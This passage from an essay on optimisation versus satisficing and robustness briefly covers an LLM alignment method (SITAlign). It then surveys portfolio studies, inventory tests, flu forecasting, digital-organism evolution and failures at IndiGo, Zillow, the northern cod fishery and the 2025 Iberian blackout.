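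In tests judged by GPT-4, SITAlign's rate of wins and ties for helpfulness was 22.3 per cent higher than that of MOD, a rival method that maximises a weighted mixture of the objectives. MOD did better on harmlessness. This is roughly as expected, because a method that only has to reach a fixed level of harmlessness has more freedom to be helpful. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on where the developer sets the threshold. When the researchers raised the threshold, helpfulness fell, while harmlessness improved slightly and then levelled off.

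The SITAlign researchers leave open whether their method reduces over-optimisation. The method removes the pressure to keep raising secondary scores, but it still maximises the main one, which is also a proxy. In the robot experiments, more unsafe movements passed a safety filter as the number of candidates grew, which is another reason for doubt. An experiment could settle the question by increasing the pressure on the main objective while a separate gold model scored both helpfulness and harmlessness.

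## Tests of optimised against simpler rules in finance, stock control, forecasting and evolution

Outside AI, researchers have often tested an optimised design against a simpler one on the same data. People cite the results as evidence for "good enough" choices, but few of the simpler designs are satisficing rules, which accept an option once it meets a set target. Some have no target, and others were optimised for an objective that includes robustness.

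### Dividing money equally

In 1952 the American economist Harry Markowitz showed how to calculate the best mix of investments for someone who cares only about the average return and how much returns vary. The calculation requires the expected return and variance of every asset, and the correlation between every pair. An investor who puts the same amount into each asset needs none of these figures.

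DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 14 optimising models with this equal split on seven sets of monthly returns. None of the 14 was consistently better than the equal split on the Sharpe ratio (the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by its standard deviation), the return after a deduction for risk, or the amount of trading.

In the test described in *1/N*, the full 2006 draft of the paper by DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, the optimising investor estimated the inputs each month from the previous 120 months and held the resulting portfolio for one month. The table gives monthly Sharpe ratios for the basic Markowitz method on three of the datasets.

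| Dataset | Best weights in hindsight | Equal split | Weights from the previous 120 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| US industry sectors | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.079 |
| National stock markets | 0.209 | 0.128 | −0.072 |
| US shares grouped by size and value | 0.536 | 0.175 | −0.003 |

Optimising would have produced far better results than an equal split if the returns had been known perfectly, but with estimated inputs it produced worse results on every dataset. The hindsight column overstates what any investor could have hoped for, because its weights were tested on the same returns they were fitted to.

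An example from the draft shows how a small error in an estimate can produce extreme portfolio weights. Two assets both have a true average return of 8 per cent and a standard deviation of 20 per cent, and their correlation is 0.99. The best portfolio is half of each. If the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9 per cent, the formula puts 635 per cent of the money into it and sells the other short for 535 per cent. The investor then expects to earn 14.4 per cent, but the true average return is still 8 per cent and the standard deviation has risen from 20 to 26 per cent. With real data, the weights were far more extreme. In the test on national markets, the weight on the world index ranged from −80,009 to 256,461 per cent.

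Most of the 14 models were designed to limit this damage. Some shrank the estimated returns towards a common value, much as Smith and Winkler recommend for the optimiser's curse, but still produced extreme weights. The more successful models minimised variance without using expected returns and did not allow bets against any asset. The standard version of this approach had a higher Sharpe ratio than the equal split on four of the six datasets in the draft's main results, but only one of those differences was statistically significant.

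One of the models used robust optimisation, but DeMiguel and colleagues did not report its results separately because its portfolio is a mixture of two others in the test, both of which did quite badly. The rule that none of the models could reliably beat was simple, but it wasn't satisficing, because it has no target, and nobody had optimised it for robustness.

### Where the 3,000 months come from

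DeMiguel and colleagues also worked out how much data the basic Markowitz method needs before it can be expected to do better than an equal split. Let S be the monthly Sharpe ratio of the true best portfolio and E that of the equal split. The benefit of choosing the best portfolio is proportional to S² − E². If the investor knows the variances and correlations but estimates the average returns of N assets from M months of data, the cost of the estimation errors is proportional to N/M. The two are equal when

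M = N / (S² − E²).

For figures based on the US stock market, S is 0.15 and E is 0.12, so 25 assets require 25/0.0081, or about 3,090 months. That is more than 250 years, whereas investors typically use five or ten years of data. Estimating the variances and correlations as well increases the requirement. The draft gives these approximate figures for an investor who has to estimate everything:

| Sharpe ratio of the best portfolio | Sharpe ratio of the equal split | Months needed, 25 assets | Months needed, 50 assets |
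|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.20 | over 200 | 600 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.15 | 0.08 | over 1,600 | over 3,200 |
| 0.15 | 0.12 | over 3,000 | over 6,000 |

The figure of 3,000 months therefore comes from a market where an equal split is already close to the best portfolio, so optimising can add little. When the best portfolio is twice as good as the equal split and has a high Sharpe ratio, about 17 years of data may be enough.

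The researchers also simulated returns that followed the optimising models' own assumptions and whose statistical properties never changed. With 10 assets, the basic method still did worse than the equal split when it used 120 or 360 months of data, and did better only with 6,000. Since conditions were constant, the shortfall with less data came from estimation error, which is a fault in the investor's model of the world.

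### The case for optimising

Kritzman, Page and Turkington (*In Defense of Optimization*, 2010) argued that the earlier studies had given the optimiser bad forecasts. An investor who extrapolates from the past five years, for example, may expect cash to earn more than shares because it recently did. The researchers built more than 50,000 optimised portfolios from 1,028 series of returns, using three simple alternatives to such forecasts. The first ignored expected returns and minimised variance, the second used long-run averages from before the test began, and the third used all the data available at each date. The optimised portfolios usually did better than the equal split.

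The two studies partly conflict. DeMiguel and colleagues used ten years of data in their main results and reported that using all past data made little difference.

Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the original comparison with data up to 2023, which includes the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. They tested 12 of the original rivals on six datasets, making 72 comparisons, and deducted trading costs. The table shows in how many comparisons the rival's Sharpe ratio was higher than the equal split's, with the difference statistically significant at the 10 per cent level.

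| Data used for the estimates | Significant wins over the equal split, out of 72 |
|---|---|
| Previous 60 months | 8 |
| Previous 120 months | 19 |
| All months so far | 24 |

If every rival were exactly as good as the equal split, chance alone would produce about 7 wins. The optimisers did hardly better than that with five years of data, but they won much more often with longer records, which supports the complaint about short samples. On US industries, for example, the basic Markowitz method had a Sharpe ratio of 0.06 when it used the previous 120 months and 0.39 when it used all previous months. The equal split had a ratio of 0.22.

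The original study found 5 significant wins, against 19 in the updated version with the same 120-month window. Gelmini and Uberti think this is probably because recent markets have been more volatile, and active strategies tend to do well in volatile markets. But no single strategy won on every dataset and measure, and an investor has to pick one in advance. Gelmini and Uberti also tested a newer method that gives every asset the same share of the portfolio's risk instead of the same share of the money. With the 120-month window, this method had a significantly higher Sharpe ratio than the equal split on three datasets, which was more datasets than for any other strategy, but a lower one on the smallest dataset.

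Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2025) restated their case in a short article on the website of State Street, a financial company where Turkington works. They wrote that preferring an equal split implies that all information about returns, risks and correlations is worthless. This goes too far, because the information may be valuable and using it can still do more harm than good if the investor's estimates are poor enough.

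How much an investor gains from optimising depends on how well they can forecast returns. Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (2019), in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization*, found that even a modest ability to forecast makes optimising substantially better than splitting money equally across assets. An investor with that ability also benefits from considering more assets, whereas one without it has another return to estimate wrongly for each asset added.

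### An equal split as the answer to a modest target

Long and colleagues tested an investor who sets a target, which none of these other studies did. For a portfolio without bets against any asset, their robust satisficing model reduced to a simple rule that makes the largest holding as small as possible while meeting a target for the average past return and staying within a limit on past losses.

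Suppose two shares have returned 4 and 10 per cent a year on average, and the limit on losses doesn't matter. An equal split would have returned 7 per cent, so the rule chooses it for any target up to 7. For a target of 8.5 per cent, the rule puts three-quarters of the money into the second share. A robust satisficer with a modest target therefore splits the money equally, but someone who always splits equally would do so even when an equal split misses the target.

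Long and colleagues tested robust satisficing on ten simulated shares, using 30 past observations to choose the portfolios and 10,000 new ones to judge them. In one version, the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases was meant to stay below 10 per cent of the investor's money. The plain optimiser's portfolio met this limit on the past data, but its average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases rose to 25 per cent on the new data. For a given average return, robust satisficing often carried less risk than robust optimisation. The two methods gave similar results with 300 past observations and a loose limit on losses.

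### Twenty stores and five past samples

In the other test by Long and colleagues, a company has to stock 20 stores before it knows the demand at each one. Ordering a unit in advance costs 10. Once the company knows the demand, it can move stock between stores at a cost that depends on distance, or place emergency orders at 30 per unit. Demand at each store averages 20 units, with a standard deviation of about 10, and never exceeds 40.

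The planner has only five past samples of demand, so the average of a store's records typically differs from its true average demand by about 4 units. The plain optimiser orders stock as if those five samples were the only possible future demands.

The researchers compared three methods on 10,000 new samples. Robust satisficing had a lower average cost than robust optimisation, and lower costs at the 90th and 95th percentiles, which measure how expensive bad outcomes are. Both were much better than plain optimisation. Average costs were around 5,000, with standard errors between 1 and 5, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The results were similar when demand followed other distributions.

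Robust satisficing requires the planner to choose a target, here a percentage of the lowest cost on past data. Robust optimisation requires a radius, which is how far the true distribution of demand might lie from the recorded one. A small change in the radius could lead to a very different plan, while the results changed smoothly with the target. When the researchers gave the stores more space and allowed for much higher demand, the best radii changed greatly, but the best targets stayed about the same.

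The two methods are more alike than they appear from these results. Sim and colleagues have since proved that, in the basic model, robust satisficing with a suitably chosen target picks the same option as robust optimisation with a given radius. In linear problems like the 20-store one, increasing the radius tends to make robust optimisation switch abruptly from one extreme plan to another, while changing the target gradually also produces blends of those plans. This probably explains why the target was easier to set, and it probably accounts for some of the difference in cost.

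The winning method only had to keep cost acceptable, but it was still optimised for robustness. Long and colleagues do not rule out that robust optimisation would do better on some problems. The new samples also came from the same distribution as the five old ones, so the test measured how well the methods coped with too little data, not with a change in customers' behaviour.

In case studies of wine investments and product prices by Sim and colleagues, their prediction-based method earned a higher average reward at lower risk than simply optimising on the forecast. The advantage was largest when data were scarce, as they often are in such problems. By one rule of thumb they cite, predicting ten quantities from two known factors takes at least 1,090 observations, or more than 20 years of weekly records. This method, too, combined a target with optimisation for robustness.

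### Google Flu Trends and last week's report

Conditions changed during a long comparison of flu forecasts. In 2008 Google began using people's searches to estimate how many visits to American doctors were related to flu. Its engineers examined 50 million search queries and combined 45 variables into a model, Google Flu Trends, which they trained on data from 2003 to 2007. In a test on the following year's data, the model's estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the official figures.

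*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compared Google's model with a rule that uses one number. The rule predicts that this week's share of flu-related visits will equal the share in the latest official report, which covers the previous week. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule's average error was 0.20 percentage points and Google's was 0.38.

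In 2009 swine flu spread in the summer, but Google had trained its model on years in which flu came in winter, so the model's estimates were too low. Google then increased the number of variables to about 160. Between August 2011 and September 2013, the new version's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, sometimes by more than 50 per cent. One possible reason is that news reports about flu led healthy people to search for it. Google revised the model twice more and closed the service in 2015. The simple rule adjusted to each change as soon as the next official report arrived.

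The main analysis gave the rule the final, revised official figures, which nobody had at the time. With the figures as first published, the rule's error rises to 0.27 and Google's to 0.42, although these early figures are missing for some weeks, mostly in summer. The rule also needs a recent official report, so it could not replace Google's model where no such reports exist.

Simplicity alone does not explain the winning rule's success. Katsikopoulos and colleagues also tried predicting that each week would match the same week a year earlier. This rule is just as simple, but it missed the swine flu outbreak and had an average error of 0.73, almost twice Google's. They also tested a regression with two coefficients, refitted every week to minimise its error on past data. This optimised method was about as accurate as the winning rule, and slightly better on average with the first published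 figures.

In her *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2021), the Oxford economist Jennifer Castle argues that adaptability matters more than simplicity. Suppose flu normally accounts for 2 per cent of doctor visits, then suddenly rises to 4 per cent and stays there. A model with a fixed average of 2 per cent will be wrong by 2 points every week until someone corrects it, whereas a rule that bases each prediction on the latest figure will be wrong by 2 points only once.

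This adaptability makes the rule less accurate in stable periods. The latest report contains random variation, and the rule carries it into the next prediction, which doubles the variance of the error compared with predicting the true average. The rule also falls behind during rapid growth. If cases double every week, its prediction is always half the true figure. In *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues proposed a second rule that projects the latest trend instead of the latest level.

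### Bias and variance

Statisticians explain why a crude rule can predict better than a sophisticated model by dividing the average squared error of an estimate into two parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the gap between the truth and a method's average estimate across many samples of data. Variance measures how much the estimates differ from one sample to the next. Adding adjustable numbers to a model usually reduces its bias, because the model can fit more patterns, but increases its variance, because it also fits more of the noise.

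Suppose a shop's weekly demand averages 22 units, with a standard deviation of 10. If one manager always assumes an average of 20, that estimate has a bias of 2 and no variance, so its squared error is 4. If a second manager uses the average of the last five weeks, that estimate has no bias but a variance of 100/5, or 20. The fixed guess is better unless the second manager averages more than 25 weeks. If demand really averages 30, the fixed guess has a squared error of 100, and even a two-week average is better than that.

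An equal split, like the fixed guess, has no variance because it ignores the data, and its bias is small when the best portfolio is close to equal. A longer record reduces the optimiser's variance but does not affect the equal split, which is consistent with the optimisers' growing number of wins in the updated comparison.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues apply the same reasoning to flu. They suggest that the simple rule did well because it has no adjustable numbers and therefore no variance. But the rule's predictions do inherit the noise in the latest report, as Castle's point about random variation implies. Nobody can check how much variance contributed to Google's errors, because Google kept the model secret. The reasoning also holds only if the new cases resemble the old ones, so it cannot by itself explain the failure in 2009, when the seasonal pattern changed.

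A complex model can also have low variance if its designer is strict about what to include. In Castle's example, an analyst tests 10,000 possible variables, nearly all of them irrelevant, and keeps only those with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of looking so useful by accident. On average, only one irrelevant variable is kept. But the strict test may also exclude variables with real but weak effects.

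Results from other forecasting problems are mixed. Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite a review of 97 published comparisons by Green and Armstrong, in which complex methods increased forecasting error by 27 per cent on average. They also describe a rule some managers use, which predicts that customers who have bought nothing for nine months will not buy again. The rule misclassified 23 per cent of an airline's customers and 17 per cent of a clothing company's, while a standard statistical model misclassified 27 and 25 per cent. For an online CD retailer, the two were equally accurate. Castle, however, points out that a highly complex method won the M4 competition, a large contest among forecasting methods.

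Katsikopoulos and colleagues expect simple rules to do best when the future may differ from the past in unpredictable ways, and complex models when conditions are stable. They cite a finding that economists' forecasts beat simple rules for government spending, which changes slowly, but did worse for interest rates, which are volatile. The flu results suggest, however, that when conditions change, a simple rule helps only if it responds to the change, and a rule that repeats last year's figure does not.

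### Slow copiers that tolerate mutations

Evolution offers a test that requires no estimation. Wilke and colleagues (2001) studied short computer programs that copy themselves, compete for processing time and occasionally mutate, in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates leads to survival of the flattest*. They evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors, under conditions that were identical except that one population had four times the mutation rate of the other.

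In 12 of the 40 pairs, the most common program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. Wilke and colleagues then made the programs in each of these pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. The faster program won when mutations were rare, but in all 12 pairs the slower one took over as the mutation rate rose.

The slower programs won because mutations did them less harm. Biologists picture all possible programs as a landscape, with similar programs next to each other and height showing how fast each one copies itself. The fast programs were on high, steep peaks, where a small change to a program usually slowed it a lot. The slower ones were on lower, flatter ground, hence the paper's phrase "survival of the flattest".

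A simplified calculation shows how the switch happens. Suppose a fast program makes 1.5 copies in the time a slow one makes 1, and that 80 per cent of mutations ruin the fast program but only 40 per cent ruin the slow one. If each copy has U mutations on average, occurring at random, the numbers of working copies are

fast: 1.5 × e^(−0.8U)

slow: 1 × e^(−0.4U).

With no mutations, the fast program makes 50 per cent more working copies than the slow one. At about one mutation per copy, both make 0.67 working copies. At two, the fast program makes 0.30 and the slow one makes 0.45.

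The slower programs were not satisficers, since no program had a target or stopped improving once it was good enough. Selection favoured whichever family of programs, mutants included, reproduced fastest on average. At high mutation rates this favoured robust programs, so the winners were optimised for robustness. A biologist who measured only how fast unmutated programs reproduced would have been using the wrong objective, and so would have picked the wrong winner.

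The slower programs were more robust to random changes in their own code. The environment stayed the same throughout, so the experiment did not test whether they would also cope better with a new one. A program that tolerates changes to its code may still do badly if different tasks earn it processing time.

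## What failures of working systems show

Unlike the self-copying programs, airlines, power grids and fisheries have to cope with changing surroundings. When one of them fails, several things have usually gone wrong at once. Official inquiries, company accounts and peer-reviewed studies can sometimes trace the failure to a margin that someone removed, or to someone pursuing an objective based on a wrong model of the world. But we would have to compare many systems, not just study one collapse, to learn whether lean systems fail more often than others.

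### Firms that keep little stock

In just-in-time production, parts arrive shortly before the factory needs them. The method began at Toyota in Japan and spread around the world. It saves the cost of holding stock, but that stock would also help protect the factory against late deliveries.

Ortiz (2023), in *Spread Too Thin*, found that American firms that adopted just-in-time had higher and less volatile sales on average, but were more sensitive to supply conditions across the economy and to bad weather that hit their suppliers. The weather result is more convincing than the others because firms do not choose when a storm hits a supplier. The other results are harder to interpret because firms choose whether to adopt just-in-time, so adopters may differ from other firms in many ways.

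Ortiz then fitted a model of the whole economy to the data. In the model's lean economy, firms' profits in normal times were 8.8 per cent higher than in an economy like that of the 1970s and 1980s, when just-in-time production was less common, but output fell much further in a supply disruption. In an earlier version of *Spread Too Thin*, Ortiz (2022) compared the lean economy with one that had no just-in-time production. Firms were worth 1.3 per cent more in the lean economy, but its output fell about 15 per cent further in a disruption (by 4.6 per cent rather than 4 per cent, for example).

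Lean production can still be a reasonable choice given these figures. Suppose it raises profit by 8.8 per cent in a normal year and costs the firm an extra 50 per cent of a normal year's profit in a disrupted one. The firm then gains overall if fewer than about one year in seven is disrupted. An owner who knows the odds could reasonably accept this, although the calculation leaves out losses to customers who depend on the firm's deliveries.

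### Car makers and the chip shortage

When the pandemic began in 2020, many car makers expected sales to slump and cancelled orders for computer chips. Sales recovered sooner than expected, but by then chip factories had promised their capacity to computer and phone makers. Choi (2023), in *Just-in-time for supply chains in turbulent times*, notes that the business press blamed just-in-time production for the shortage, and cites an estimate that car makers lost $210 billion of output worldwide in one year.

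After the 2011 earthquake and tsunami cut off many of its suppliers, Toyota asked them to keep several months' supply of chips, more than most of its rivals held. When chips ran short in early 2021, it kept most of its factories running while Ford, General Motors and Volkswagen cut production. But by September it had to cut its own planned global output by about 40 per cent. The stock could cover an interruption of a few months, but the shortage lasted about two years.

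The comparison is suggestive, but it involves only a handful of firms that differed in more than their inventories. A bad sales forecast also explains much of the shortage, since car makers would have needed less inventory if they had kept their orders in place.

### An airline's rosters

In December 2025 IndiGo, India's largest airline, cancelled more than 2,500 flights and delayed over 1,800 in three days, affecting more than 300,000 passengers, according to The Wire's *DGCA Fines IndiGo Rs 22.2 Crore After December Flight Chaos*. Business Standard counted over 4,200 cancellations between 1 and 9 December. New rules against pilot fatigue, which lengthened weekly rest and restricted night flying, triggered the disruption.

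After an official inquiry, India's aviation regulator, the DGCA, listed "over-optimisation of operations" among the main causes of IndiGo's December disruption, along with poor preparation for the new rules and weak management (News On AIR, 2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Rs 22.20 Crore Penalty Imposed on IndiGo for December Fiasco* quotes an official as saying that the airline had designed its rosters to maximise duty periods, with little room for recovery.

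Suppose an airline has 100 pilots and its roster needs 95 of them each day. If new rules keep 8 pilots at home, the airline is 3 short and has to cancel flights, which leaves aircraft and crews in the wrong cities for later flights. A roster that needs only 88 pilots would still have 4 to spare, but the airline pays for the extra pilots every day.

IndiGo's managers had known about the new rules for months, though. The government told the Parliament of India that the regulator had consulted the industry and phased the rules in during July and November 2025, and that IndiGo had promised full compliance. The airline's rosters had little slack, but they were also poorly suited to the new limits, under which an optimiser would have scheduled fewer flights or hired more pilots.

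SpiceJet, a rival airline, ran 100 additional flights to carry IndiGo's stranded passengers. Wolters Kluwer's *When Competition Failed Its Stress Test* treats this as evidence that an airline could adapt to the rules without a similar collapse, but it doesn't show whether SpiceJet coped because of larger reserves or better planning.

Outsiders cannot easily check the inquiry's reasoning, because the regulator announced that the committee's report was confidential. The regulator had also overseen the introduction of the rules, and it publicly called the airline solely responsible. IndiGo (2026) disclosed in its stock exchange filing fines of 222 million rupees and an order to provide a bank guarantee of 500 million rupees, which the regulator will release in stages as it verifies reforms.

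### Zillow's house prices

Zillow, an American property website, used an algorithm to forecast house prices, bought homes directly from their owners, then repaired and resold them. It planned to earn $20 billion a year this way. In November 2021 it announced that it would close the home-buying business and cut its workforce by about a quarter.

Zillow at first blamed a labour shortage, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that it had overpaid for homes and later had to sell them at a discount. Bisnow's *Zillow To Shut Down Tech-Enabled Home-Flipping Operation, Slash Workforce By 25%* reported that the company had more than 9,800 unsold homes. The chief executive, Rich Barton, said house prices had proved far less predictable than the company had expected. According to GeekWire's *Zillow 2.0*, the home-flipping business lost $881 million in 2021, including $405 million of write-downs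 on homes in the second half of the year.

American house prices rose by nearly 20 per cent in the year to August 2021 (Carlson, 2021, *What the rest of us can learn from Zillow's real estate stumbles*), so the housing market had not crashed. Zillow first overestimated prices and then underestimated them. Resale prices late in the year beat its expectations, so its write-downs were $160 million below the middle of its own forecast range.

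A buyer like Zillow can lose money even when its forecasts are right on average. Suppose every home in a town is worth $300,000, and the algorithm values half of them at $315,000 and half at $285,000. Owners who know what their homes are worth accept only the high offers, so the company overpays by $15,000 on every purchase. This is close to the optimiser's curse, except that the sellers do the selecting. Zillow's published results don't show how much of its loss arose this way.

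A buyer can protect itself by offering less than the forecast value, but it will then buy fewer homes, and Zillow's plan depended on buying many. The main fault was a poor model of house prices. Expanding the business before testing the model in a volatile market made the loss much larger.

### Northern cod

The best-known collapse of a managed fishery is that of Newfoundland's northern cod. Canada took control of the waters within 200 nautical miles of its coast in 1977, and then set yearly quotas intended to take about a fifth of the stock. Managers deliberately kept this share below the one that would have given the largest catch according to the scientists' model, so they believed they had a margin of safety.

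That margin depended on knowing how many fish there were. The estimates relied partly on the catch rates of commercial trawlers, which fish where cod are densest, so their catches can stay high while the stock shrinks. If managers believe there are 1 million tonnes of cod, they will allow a catch of 200,000 tonnes. If there are really only 500,000 tonnes, the fleet takes 40 per cent of the stock. If managers keep the same quota while the stock declines, that share grows each year.

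In 1990 an official review led by Leslie Harris, a Canadian university president, concluded that scientists had overestimated the northern cod stock and that the fleet had been taking far more than the intended share. The government lowered the quota too slowly and closed the fishery in July 1992. By then the stock had shrunk by well over 90 per cent since the early 1960s. The closure put about 30,000 people out of work.

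Some scientists gave more weight to unusually cold water, which may have killed cod or driven them elsewhere. Either way, a modest target did not save the fishery. Managers had chosen to take less than the maximum catch, but they set their target as a share of the stock, which was much smaller than they thought.

Holling and Meffe (1996), in *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management*, argued more broadly that managing nature for a steady yield can make it more vulnerable. A forestry agency that puts out every small fire gets a steady supply of timber for years, but dead wood builds up and eventually feeds a fire too large to stop. Meanwhile, the agency's success encourages sawmills and towns to depend on the timber. Because control makes the forest more flammable, this argument doesn't depend on unexpected sparks, unlike the highly optimized tolerance of Carlson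 and Doyle's forest. Holling and Meffe's "Golden Rule" is that managers should preserve the critical types and ranges of natural variation.

The northern cod is a poor test of this argument, because overfishing would shrink a stock whether or not management had reduced its natural variation. *The Pathology of Command and Control* argues more generally that the theory is hard to apply or test because researchers have stated it inconsistently and informally. A manager would need to know in advance which kinds of variation are critical. If researchers can identify them only after a collapse, the theory will seem to fit every collapse.

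### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power in Europe's most severe blackout for more than 20 years. Some commentators blamed a grid that ran too lean, with too few conventional power stations. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, summarises the findings of the 49 regulators and grid specialists who investigated.

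The failure began with voltage, which grid operators control largely through reactive power, the power that flows back and forth in alternating-current lines without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines tend to raise voltage, and equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers it. Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output. If a plant absorbs 20 units while producing 100 megawatts, it absorbs only 10 when its output halves, even if the voltage is already too high.

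Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that just after 12:32, several large renewable plants reduced their output and the voltage rose. At 12:32:57 a protection system disconnected a transformer near Granada, which removed 355 megawatts of generation. The lost plants no longer absorbed reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. The grid lost another 727 megawatts at 12:33:16 and 928 megawatts in the next two seconds. By 12:33:24 the peninsula had lost its last link to the rest of Europe.

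The panel's findings support the claim that thin margins are dangerous. Its simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Spain also allowed its main grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times, although the rules required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. That left a margin of at most 5 kilovolts, compared with 15 or 20 under the 420-kilovolt limit used elsewhere in Europe. But voltages were below 420 kilovolts a minute before the first transformer disconnected, so a stricter limit might not have been enough on its own.

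Some of the margin existed but could not be brought into use quickly enough. Spain's grid has reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, but at 12:32 only about 58 per cent of their capacity was connected. Operators had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when voltage was low, and had to reconnect them by hand. The emergency plans worked as designed by cutting off customers, but they were designed for the wrong threat. Cutting off customers helps when there is too little generation, but it can raise voltage further when voltage is already too high.

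It is much less clear whether optimising had removed the margins. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* attributes the collapse to many interacting factors, and most of them look like outdated rules, poor compliance or slow equipment rather than effects of optimisation. The voltage limit and the fixed proportions came from Spanish regulations. Some plants had set their protective equipment to disconnect them sooner than the rules allowed.

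The best evidence for the optimisation explanation comes from EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026). EPRI, an American research institute, found that the number of voltage-controlling power stations scheduled for that day was the lowest of 2025. One had become unavailable the night before, and nobody replaced it. EPRI listed "market-driven dispatch patterns" among the causes. An electricity market selects the cheapest plants. On a sunny spring day those are rarely the gas plants that control voltage, so the grid operator has to pay some of them to run as well.

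Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's review, and Spanish generators had an interest in its conclusions. Red Eléctrica (2025), the grid operator, had blamed generators for failing to control voltage as the rules required. The panel partly supported both sides. It found that there was too little reserve, but also that several large conventional power stations delivered the required reactive power less than 75 per cent of the time. A schedule that relied on those stations had a smaller margin than it appeared to.

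The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) puts more weight on governance. Renewable plants were technically able to control voltage, but the rules did not require them to. Red Eléctrica had identified the gap and was waiting for the regulator to approve a change. The evidence is weakest for the popular explanation that the grid had too little inertia (the steadying effect of heavy spinning machinery). According to the panel's simulations, even much higher inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of Europe.

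Three weeks later, a blackout in North Macedonia also began with high voltage. Another expert panel concluded that the grid had been running above its 420-kilovolt limit until all the transformers between its two main voltage levels disconnected (ENTSO-E, 2026). A system can therefore lose its margin without anyone gaining much from it. In both blackouts, there is far stronger evidence that more margin would have helped than that optimisation had removed it.

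### What spare power stations cost

Since 30 April 2025, Red Eléctrica has kept more conventional power stations available than before. El Periódico's *Red Eléctrica cifra en 666 millones el coste de la 'operación reforzada'* (2026) reports the company's estimate that this cost €666 million up to March 2026, or 2.12 per cent of the total cost of the electricity system. A typical household on the regulated tariff paid about 4 cents a day for this. The company did not explain its method or say how many of these power stations it would have used anyway.

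Red Eléctrica later put the total cost of "reinforced operation" up to August 2026 at €783 million (Diario de Mallorca, 2026, *Red Eléctrica cifra en 783 millones el coste de la 'operación reforzada'*). The consultancy NERA estimated €1.94 billion (Leal, 2026, *Los españoles han pagado 2.000 millones de euros desde el apagón*). Measuring the cost of a margin requires estimating how the system would have run without it, and the resulting figures can differ by more than a factor of two.

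If another blackout would cost €3 billion, the extra power stations would have to prevent one every five years to cover their cost at Red Eléctrica's figure of about €590 million a year. At NERA's figure, they would have to prevent one roughly every two years. Spain went far longer than that without a blackout on this scale before 2025, so permanent extra capacity looks expensive unless the risk has grown.

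Adjusting the existing plants may be cheaper. By September 2026, 275 renewable plants that could not control voltage on the day of the blackout were doing so. The extra power stations cost €516 million in the last eight months of 2025 and €267 million in 2026 up to August. Red Eléctrica's head of operations, Concepción Sánchez, also said that conventional power stations were now complying well, but she did not say how much each change had contributed to the fall in cost. She expects the cost to keep falling and says the remaining obstacle is the lack of a rule on how much voltage may vary within its limits.

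Fast reorganisation has also made up for a lack of slack after a shock. In February 1997 a fire destroyed the factory that made nearly all of Toyota's brake valves. Toyota kept very little stock of them, so most of its Japanese assembly lines soon stopped. Dozens of other suppliers improvised production of the valves, and most of the lines were running again about a week after the fire, long before the valve maker had fully recovered. An ordinary safety stock of a few days would have run out before then. But the recovery relied on other firms having spare machines and workers, so Toyota avoided holding slack partly because its suppliers had some.

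### Failures that leave a record

These cases became well known because the systems collapsed. Suppose 90 of 100 airlines run tight rosters, the other 10 keep large reserves, and a new rule grounds one in ten of each kind. Nine of the ten grounded airlines will have had tight rosters. Someone who reads only about those ten will probably blame the rosters, although they made no difference to an airline's chance of being grounded.

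Hindsight adds to the bias. An investigator can nearly always name a reserve that would have prevented a failure, because almost any system would have survived with enough spare pilots, chips or reactors. A planner doesn't know beforehand which reserve the system will need, so they have to pay for many kinds, most of which will never be used.

Lean systems that keep working attract much less attention than those that fail. On 22 April 2026, Britain's grid got a record 98.8 per cent of its power from zero-carbon sources for half an hour, which UKERC mentions in its article on the blackout. The British grid operator has been learning to run the system with fewer and fewer fossil-fuel plants. If the grid had failed during that half-hour, an inquiry would have spent months on the gas plants that weren't running.

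Margins that prevent a disaster are just as hard to see. If Spain has no further blackouts, the extra power stations may have prevented one, or none may have been coming. Their cost shows up on every electricity bill but their benefit doesn't, so a company or government under pressure to save money can easily cut a margin that is working.

Near misses can provide some of the evidence that blackouts alone can't. EPRI notes that high voltage had often disconnected Spanish generators and customers before April 2025 without causing a general blackout. The expert panel recommends that grid operators investigate every unexpected generator disconnection in normal operation. With records from these investigations, researchers could count how often a thin margin leads to a small problem and how often to a large one.

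Studies of many firms, like the one by Ortiz, avoid much of this bias because they include firms that came through a disruption unharmed. But they can have the opposite bias if the worst-hit firms go bankrupt and drop out of the data. Lean firms would then look safer than they are, because some of their heaviest losses would be missing.
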